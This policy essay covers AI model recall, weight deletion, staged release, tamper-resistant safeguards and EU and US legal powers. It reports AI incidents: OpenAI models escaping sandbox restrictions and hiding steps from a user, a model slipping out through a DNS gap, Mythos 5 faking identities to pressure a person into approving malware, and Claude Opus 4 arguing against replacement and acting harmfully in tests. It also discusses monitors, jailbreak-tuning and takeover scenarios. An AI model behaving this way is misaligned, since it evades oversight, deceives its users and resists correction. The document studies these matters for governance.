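A developer cannot recall published weights, but it could promise more than this. Before release, it could record which companies host the model, publish the hashes of its files, and name the person who would decide whether to issue a warning. It could also get the largest hosts to agree to suspend the model on request. The four cases suggest that this agreement must be made in advance, because Microsoft's withdrawal did not stop OctoAI from hosting the model.

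### Measures that have to come before release

The irreversibility of a release makes "every pre-release action all the more important", according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). One such action is testing the model as an attacker would use it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after fine-tuning. An open model would therefore cross a threshold at a lower measured ability than a hosted model, which keeps its classifiers and account checks.

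Casper and colleagues found only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning (deliberately training a model to behave dangerously) before release. In August 2025, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points lower than one of its leading closed models on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open models of the time did about as well.

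#### Filtering the training data

A developer can keep a model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data, but this requires training a new model from the start, so it can't change a model that is already public.

The most detailed public test is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. (Kyle O'Brien, who led it, is a different researcher from Joe O'Brien, the lead author of *Deployment corrections*.) The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. Their filter worked in two stages:

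1. A program searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 specialist papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking, so they stayed in.
2. A small classifier read the rest and removed those that seemed to be about dangerous biology. This took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

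A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data. This removes more harmless biology but also more of the dangerous material.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. They had to repair the test first, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary one on the repaired test and about as well on unrelated subjects.

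They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (words and parts of words) of related scientific text. This took 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. The filtered models largely resisted this training, and the team reports a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training.

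Filtering is limited by scale and subject matter. The models tested were tiny by current standards, and Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for the much larger gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work when a developer can remove most of a scientific field, but less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It may be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

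The third limit is that a model can use information it never learned. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An attacker could supply such passages by connecting the model to a search engine or giving it textbooks. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model gives limited extra help to a person who can find the information that way. That seems right for a single fact, but a model that can combine many papers into a plan might still save an attacker a lot of time.

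#### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or to suppress dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. An attacker can try to undo either kind of training with fine-tuning, so researchers have tried to make it harder to reverse, with mostly poor results.

| Safeguard | Amount of fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and unlearning | Dozens of steps | Often undone |
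| Leading unlearning methods, in one set of attacks | As few as ten unrelated examples | Undone |
| The most resistant methods, attacked by outside researchers | Several hundred steps | Undone |
| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Mostly held |

Developers often report that these defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues found that the defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. The developers may have tried too few kinds of attack. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open models, some with extra defences. Current defences largely failed. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to respond to a jailbreak.

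Even harmless fine-tuning can remove a safeguard. Circuit breaking is a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working when Kyle O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the effect of the filtering remained. Unlike the filtering, however, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Combining the two methods therefore protected models better than either alone, but no combination protected against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

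The number of steps a defence withstands can also make it sound stronger than it is. The team's 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. If renting each chip cost $3 an hour, the attack would cost about $100. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle may be finding good training examples, though they consider it unclear how difficult that is. A defence that holds for 10,000 steps will stop a casual user but might barely slow a well-funded group.

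A newer idea is to concentrate a dangerous ability in one part of the model and leave that part out of the published weights. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have done this only at small scale.

#### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer the model through an API before publishing the weights. It can then watch how people use the model, repair the safeguards and still withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can also let customers fine-tune the hosted model. Casper and colleagues suggest leaving this fine-tuning largely unrestricted so that the developer sees realistic misuse before it loses control of the model.

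Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk that people could use the model for harmful as well as useful purposes. Vetted security partners tested it first. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is a useful precedent for staged release, though the account comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write.

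The right length for the first stage depends on how long dangers take to appear. Amazon reported its jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 two days after the model's release, so a short API stage would have revealed it, but Anthropic's missing classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months. Some dangers come from tools and prompting methods that do not exist yet, and no reasonable delay would catch those.

Some researchers hope developers can permanently keep a form of control over models they release. One approach keeps part of the model on the developer's servers, and customers run the rest, which they can't use without the missing part. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another approach encrypts the weights so that people can run the model only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues report that this currently works only for models with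 tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. They note that a model restricted in either way is not really open-weight.

### What openness offers in return

People who run their own copy of a model avoid the disruption that hosted customers face. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. A team using an open model would have kept its tool, because neither the developer nor a government could have switched it off remotely. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt open models to their own systems and use them on networks without an internet connection. Hospitals and government agencies that run open models can keep sensitive data on their own premises.

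Publishing a model's weights also makes safety research easier. Some ways of studying how a model works need direct access to the weights, and the tests in *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance* required modifying them. A published model remains available for study after its developer loses interest. Comfy-Org preserved Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly so that people could test older software.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Withdrawing the original models now would not take them away from the people who use them for this. In 2023, Joe O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers of the most capable models keep control over access. Tse and colleagues prefer to base the decision on each model's risks and benefits.

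Part of that decision is a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that a serious danger comes to light only after release, H the harm it would cause, and s the share of that harm that withdrawing the model would have prevented. The expected cost of giving up recall is then

p × s × H

Suppose the harm would be $1 billion, the chance of it (p) is 2%, and withdrawal would have prevented half of it (s = 0.5). Giving up the ability to recall the model then costs $10 million on average, so publishing the weights is worthwhile only if openness brings more than $10 million in extra benefits. If six months of API access before publication would reveal three-quarters of such dangers, p falls to 0.5% and the cost to $2.5 million. These numbers are invented, and s could be much smaller if attackers can easily switch to another model.

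The calculation also treats each release separately. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, even if each one looks acceptable alone. A developer that realises this after its fifth release can hold back the sixth, but the first five will stay in circulation.

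## Deleting weights and ending internal use

A developer that has never published a model's weights can still destroy them. Withdrawal alone leaves the weights on the developer's computers, where an outsider could steal them or an employee could misuse them. Deletion removes both dangers for the developer's own copy. It does not further reduce misuse by ordinary customers, who lost access when the developer withdrew the model.

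Weights are easy to steal once someone has access to them. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. Anthropic's 2025 policy required strong security for models above its thresholds, but that standard was not meant to stop insiders working for a foreign state, or "sophisticated" insiders who had standing access to the machines that process weights or could request it. A withdrawn model protected to that standard would still have been vulnerable to them.

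### What deletion misses

A developer usually has many copies of a model's weights. Training saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and engineers make fine-tuned and compressed versions. Automatic backups may duplicate all of these. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for strict rules on copies of weights inside the company and allowed storage only on approved systems, which should make it easier to list every copy. Even so, if a developer has 40 copies and its staff have an independent 98% chance of finding and erasing each one, the chance that they erase all 40 is 0.98^40, or about 45%.

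Some partners have their own copies of the weights. AWS, for example, runs Claude models on Bedrock from its own copy, so Anthropic would need AWS to delete that copy and any backups. A customer with a copy on a classified network might refuse to delete it, or might not let anyone confirm the deletion.

Deleting a model's weights does not affect copies that have already been stolen. It may make matters worse, because the developer can no longer study the model to learn what the thief can do with it or test defences against it. A developer that suspects a theft has a good reason to keep one well-guarded copy.

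A model's abilities can also survive in other models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, often to get a smaller and cheaper version. Outsiders also do this without permission. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated campaign of this kind. A distilled model is usually weaker than its source, but it may still have learned the dangerous ability.

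The developer also keeps the training data, the code and the people who built the model. If it regretted deleting the weights, it could probably train a close equivalent, though that would take some months and a lot of computing power.

### How an outsider could check

Outsiders cannot prove that no copy of a model's weights remains, but they can make a false claim of deletion risky. The simplest evidence is a signed statement from a named officer who could face penalties for lying. A record of every copy, its hash and the machines that have loaded it is better, because an auditor can compare it with the company's storage and network logs. The company has to keep this record from the start, since reconstructing it later would depend on the staff being audited.

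Encryption allows a stronger check on deletion. If a company stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the key in a tamper-resistant device, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. An auditor can watch the key being destroyed, but still has to trust that nobody saved an unencrypted copy, which an insider could try to take from a machine's memory while the model was running.

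Long-term access would probably reveal more than a single visit. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator could question engineers and follow the storage logs for months.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models or algorithms because it objected to how the companies had collected or used people's data. None of the cases concerned a dangerous capability.

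| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data through a quiz app | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it even in part |
| Everalbum, a photo-storage company | 2021 | Misleading users about facial recognition while training it on their photos | Models and algorithms built with those photos |
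| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its Kurbo app | 2022 | Collecting children's data without their parents' consent | The data and the algorithms derived from it |
| Ring, Amazon's home-camera company | 2023 | Letting staff view private videos and using them to train algorithms without consent | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

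Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and had to confirm in writing that it had done so. The FTC could demand records and further reports, and a company that breaks such an order risks civil penalties. But the order did not require an outside expert to search Everalbum's servers, so the FTC had to rely mostly on the company's word that it had complied. Rite Aid's order also required the company to tell third parties to delete their copies.

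These orders offer useful wording for a deletion duty. The Cambridge Analytica order covered anything that came from the data "in whole or in part", and similar wording applied to a dangerous model would cover the versions its developer had distilled from it. It could also cover much of the developer's product line, if the model's output had been used to train its successors. Everalbum settled over narrow facial recognition software, but a leading AI company would have far more to lose and would presumably fight a similar order.

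### Reasons to keep a withdrawn model

Investigators may need a model long after an incident. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian-language report, describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June 2026, which OpenAI discovered 54 days later, on 11 August. Logs are usually enough to establish what happened, but investigators need the model itself to test whether it would do it again or whether a proposed safeguard would stop it.

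Repeated tests can also show how hard a fault is to correct. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a summer test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware. Anthropic's review found that the model was hard to divert from this attack and that telling it it was on the wrong path did little. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way, but others could test that claim properly only if the old model still exists.

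A developer may also want to bring the model back. Fable 5 returned after 18 days with a new classifier, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had deleted its weights in June. A mistaken withdrawal causes some weeks of disruption, but undoing a mistaken deletion takes a new training run, so deletion should require considerably stronger evidence.

The most contested reason for caution is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) raises this possibility and calls it the most speculative of its reasons. The post also gives a reason that applies whether or not models can be harmed. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no ethical way to make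 that case. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely.

That hope is plausible, but the post describes no experiment comparing models that know of the promise with models that do not. The hope also conflicts with the case for deletion, because a cautious developer might most want to destroy a model that takes harmful actions to avoid replacement.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

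On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a small, low-cost first step. Keeping models available to customers is expensive because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served, but an unused model only has to be stored.

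Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its answers. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers about retirement were mostly neutral. They included requests for a standard interview process and for more help for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under these rules, on 5 January 2026. Paying users of the Claude app kept access to Opus 3, and others could request it through the API. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models.

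Preserving a model's weights may not be enough to make it usable again. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights but wanted the company to do more. In the comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader suggested restarting old models from time to time. Another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously. The first replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, but conceded that reinstalling all the software an old model depends on might be difficult. Investigators testing a withdrawn model years later would have the same difficulty, so developers should preserve that software too.

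For almost four months, the commitment could have conflicted with Anthropic's safety framework. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in the framework to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them, while in the November post it promised to keep the weights of every released model and stated no exception. In most cases it could have kept both promises by first moving the weights to an isolated network, which the framework allowed. If that also failed, it would have had to break one of the promises, possibly when theft was imminent.

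Safety should have come first, and one sentence in the November post could have said so. Anthropic instead dropped the deletion clause, which removed the conflict, whether or not it meant to do so. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* was still online unchanged in October 2026.

A developer could write a rule that preserves a dangerous model while limiting access to it. The developer would keep one encrypted copy offline, erase the rest, and split the key so that no employee could open the copy alone. An outside body could hold one part of the key. The rule would also need to cover what happens if the company fails, since Anthropic, for example, guarantees preservation only for its own lifetime. Because weights are valuable property, a bankruptcy court might sell them to a buyer with weaker security.

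### When staff keep using a withdrawn model

Withdrawing a model from customers does not stop the developer's own staff from using it. The deployment standards in Anthropic's 2025 framework covered employees as well as customers, but the framework's withdrawal clause did not specify whether employees would also lose access. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected internal use because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

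Whether internal use should end depends on what the danger is. If a developer withdrew a model because outsiders could use it to make weapons, it might reasonably let a few screened and monitored employees continue. If the danger is what the model does on its own, staff use could be riskier than public use, because employees may connect the model to the company's source code and research computers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable.

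#### A long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from staff

OpenAI faced the second kind of danger with an unreleased model built to work on hard problems for long periods. The Indian Express article *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* identifies it as the model that OpenAI claimed had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring.

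In one incident, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The researchers told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, and the model spent more than an hour finding a way through the restrictions on its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) to post them there. In another incident, the model learned that other models had already solved its assigned problem and tried to reach their private submissions. It told the user about only a few isolated steps of this attempt.

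OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company's tests before internal release had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and retrained the model to keep track of instructions during long tasks. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions and stops the session if the model tries to get around a restriction, and it gave users more ways to watch and interrupt the model. OpenAI then restored limited access.

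The monitor addresses a weakness in older safeguards. A classifier that checks one action at a time may miss the purpose of a long sequence, because each step can look harmless. The new tests are less reassuring because OpenAI built them from failures it had already seen. OpenAI credits the trial's limited scale and monitoring with revealing the problems.

#### The September halt

On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model got out of a restricted training environment. Mediafax reports that the model was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Monitoring flagged the access after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

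If that figure counts from the first access, detection took about a tenth of the time. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the delay as a failure of the company's kill switch. OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening, which suggests that the people and rules around the switch also needed work. It also found earlier cases of agents reaching outside services by the same route, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. In some cases this was because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, so the alert treated the attempt as a failure even though requests had left the sandbox.

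OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The halt applied to its research systems, which are separate from those that serve customers, so internal use can stop while released products stay on sale. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the research systems. Business Standard reports that the company had kept a few internet connections for tasks such as logging and authentication, and that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

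OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company fixed the problems it found and built an offline environment, where it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI also claimed that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This leaves open the possibility of routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. In late October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet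 After Cyber Incidents*.

OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped and planned to start a new run instead. Stopping work on a model does not mean deleting it, and OpenAI could have good reason to keep the weights for its investigation.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages for a model: research, internal deployment and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A useful addition would be a rule that withdrawing a model from customers automatically triggers a new review of its internal use.

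### A waiting period before AI research

Anthropic's main concern about internal use is that a new model may help build the next one before anyone understands the new model well. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he also recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

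If each generation of models takes 120 days to help produce the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. The wait restricts only one use of a new model, and it does not apply to an older model found to be dangerous after months of use.

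The wait also gives staff time to find faults, but faults can take longer than 14 days to find. Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5 two days after release, while OpenAI took 54 days to find the intrusion in Australia. A 60-day wait would have been long enough for both, if the model had been used and monitored enough during that time for the fault to appear.

Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, in addition to delaying its next model's training and pausing general releases. It moved staff to security work, and Amodei reported that those staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News reports that Anthropic is building new computing systems to protect its weights from theft, and that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally.

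Restricting public access to a model while leaving internal use alone widens the gap between the models a company uses and those it sells. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap makes it harder for society to understand and respond to what AI can do, and that intervening only at public release would probably come too late for an AI capable of taking over. It refers to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a model automates AI research inside a company and builds a successor with goals its makers did not intend, years before the disaster that follows. On this view, a company that withdraws its strongest model from customers but keeps using it for research leaves the more important risk in place. Anthropic's 14-day wait narrows the gap slightly, but its pause on general releases widens it for as long as staff have models that the public does not.

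## What governments can order

Companies usually decide for themselves whether to withdraw or restrict a model, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's action took a model out of general use. The government relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals. European Union law specifically provides for recalling AI models, but the EU does not appear to have used that power.

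### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for the finished AI systems that companies build with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request three kinds of measure from a model's provider (the company that puts the model on the market) "where necessary and appropriate":

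- Steps to comply with the Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documents.
- Measures to reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one.
- Restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces a definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through products built on those models.

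The requirement for serious and substantiated concern applies to the second kind of measure but not to withdrawal or recall, so on a literal reading the Commission needs less evidence for the harshest step. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires authorities to do no more than is necessary. A provider could argue that if the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for a better classifier, it needs at least as much evidence before it can take the model off the market.

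#### Withdrawal and recall

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to deployers (people and organisations that use it for more than personal purposes).

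Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall deals with what customers already have. For a hosted model there is little difference, because rejecting every request does both. But if a customer runs a copy on its own machines, a withdrawal would stop the provider from selling more copies while letting the customer keep using the one it had. A recall would require the provider to try to get that copy shut down or returned.

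The definitions cover AI systems, while Article 93 covers models. The Commission would presumably apply the same meanings to models, but a provider could dispute this. The definition of deployer also excludes people who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall might not have to reach a hobbyist who has downloaded the weights.

These rules still apply to a model published under an open licence if it poses a systemic risk (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026, news report in Arabic). The Commission could therefore request the recall of an open-weight model, although its developer could not reach most of the copies.

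An EU withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, but a developer can estimate a user's location from an internet address and a billing record. The developer could therefore probably withdraw a model from the EU without switching it off everywhere. Some Europeans would get around the block by disguising their location.

### From a question to a recall

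The Commission would normally take several steps before requesting a withdrawal. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can first send the provider a formal request for information under Article 91. If the reply is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may hire independent experts for this, according to the passage of the Act quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission and can alert it to a systemic risk.

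The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. For example, a developer that promised a new classifier could keep its model on sale but would break the law if it later removed the classifier. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency.

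The Act also gives providers procedural rights taken from the EU's general rules on product safety. Authorities must give a company at least ten working days to respond before they decide, unless the matter is too urgent. That is a long time for people to keep using a model that can help make a weapon, so limiting the danger would depend largely on how readily the Commission invoked urgency. Article 93 sets no deadline for the provider to carry out a withdrawal.

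Article 93 uses the word "request", but Article 101 of the Act allows fines for providers that do not comply with a requested measure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

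National authorities have a separate power over high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 83*, the authorities can restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a system if its provider does not supply missing paperwork in time. That power applies to a product built on a model, so other products could keep using the same model.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

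The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers, including makers of some of the world's most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. News reports often merge the two, giving the impression that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about safety.

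The EU's requests for information followed a series of incidents over the summer. Boursorama's French-language report *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes how an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, and also mentions the attacks by three Anthropic models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's German-language article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

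A month later the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab 48 stresses that a request for information does not establish that a company broke the law. The Commission does not seem to have gone beyond such requests by early December. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. Until these are ready, it will presumably have to rely more on what companies tell it.

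Withdrawal might not have been the right remedy for the summer's incidents. The agents escaped during the companies' own tests, and some of the OpenAI models involved had not been released, so the Commission could not have taken those models off the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, but Article 93's strongest measures concern supplying models to others.

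A model's release date also affects what the Commission can do. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave providers of models already on the market two more years to comply.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

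The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, signatories must write a safety framework with risk tiers based on what the model can do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that at least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has. Signatories also run lighter tests at set trigger points, such as a change in the computing power used for training or in who can access the model.

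After release, signatories must report serious incidents to the authorities. They have two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

The Code also requires a signatory to take appropriate measures if it finds that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This is firmer than most companies' own frameworks, where withdrawal is usually optional or missing. But it shares their weakness, because the signatory sets the risk tiers and judges whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can question that judgement, but its evaluators would need considerable skill to do so convincingly.

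### The legal basis of the US order

The US order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. It threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Under the export regulations, foreign persons include companies incorporated abroad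 and people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents of the United States. Read literally, "any destination worldwide" might also have covered an American using the model in Paris.

The order covered foreign users inside the United States because giving them access counted as a "deemed export". Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

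Lutnick cited two legal provisions, both described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user in countries such as China and Russia.

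Lawyers have questioned whether these provisions support such a broad order, for three main reasons.

#### Is a model "technology"?

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter named no such item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the weights fit the definition best, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on the weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to repair the model.

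#### Is using a model an "export"?

A customer who uses a model remotely sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau treated remote access to software as outside export controls if the provider transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

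The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein makes a stronger argument that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it helps someone use a cyberweapon. This would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign access.

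#### Why every country?

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

A court may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the government withdrew the controls a week later. The court might therefore decide that there is nothing left to rule on, and the department could use the same theory again.

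### The terms on which the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two letters. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the first, dated 26 June, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The letter also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under the original controls.

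On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to three things:

- It would look for security risks and deal with them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic said it had promised the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised technical staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.

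These terms resemble the binding commitments that the EU's Article 93 allows, but nobody outside the two parties set the standard Anthropic had to meet. The terms also cover models that did not yet exist, which gives the government influence over releases that no law requires it to approve.

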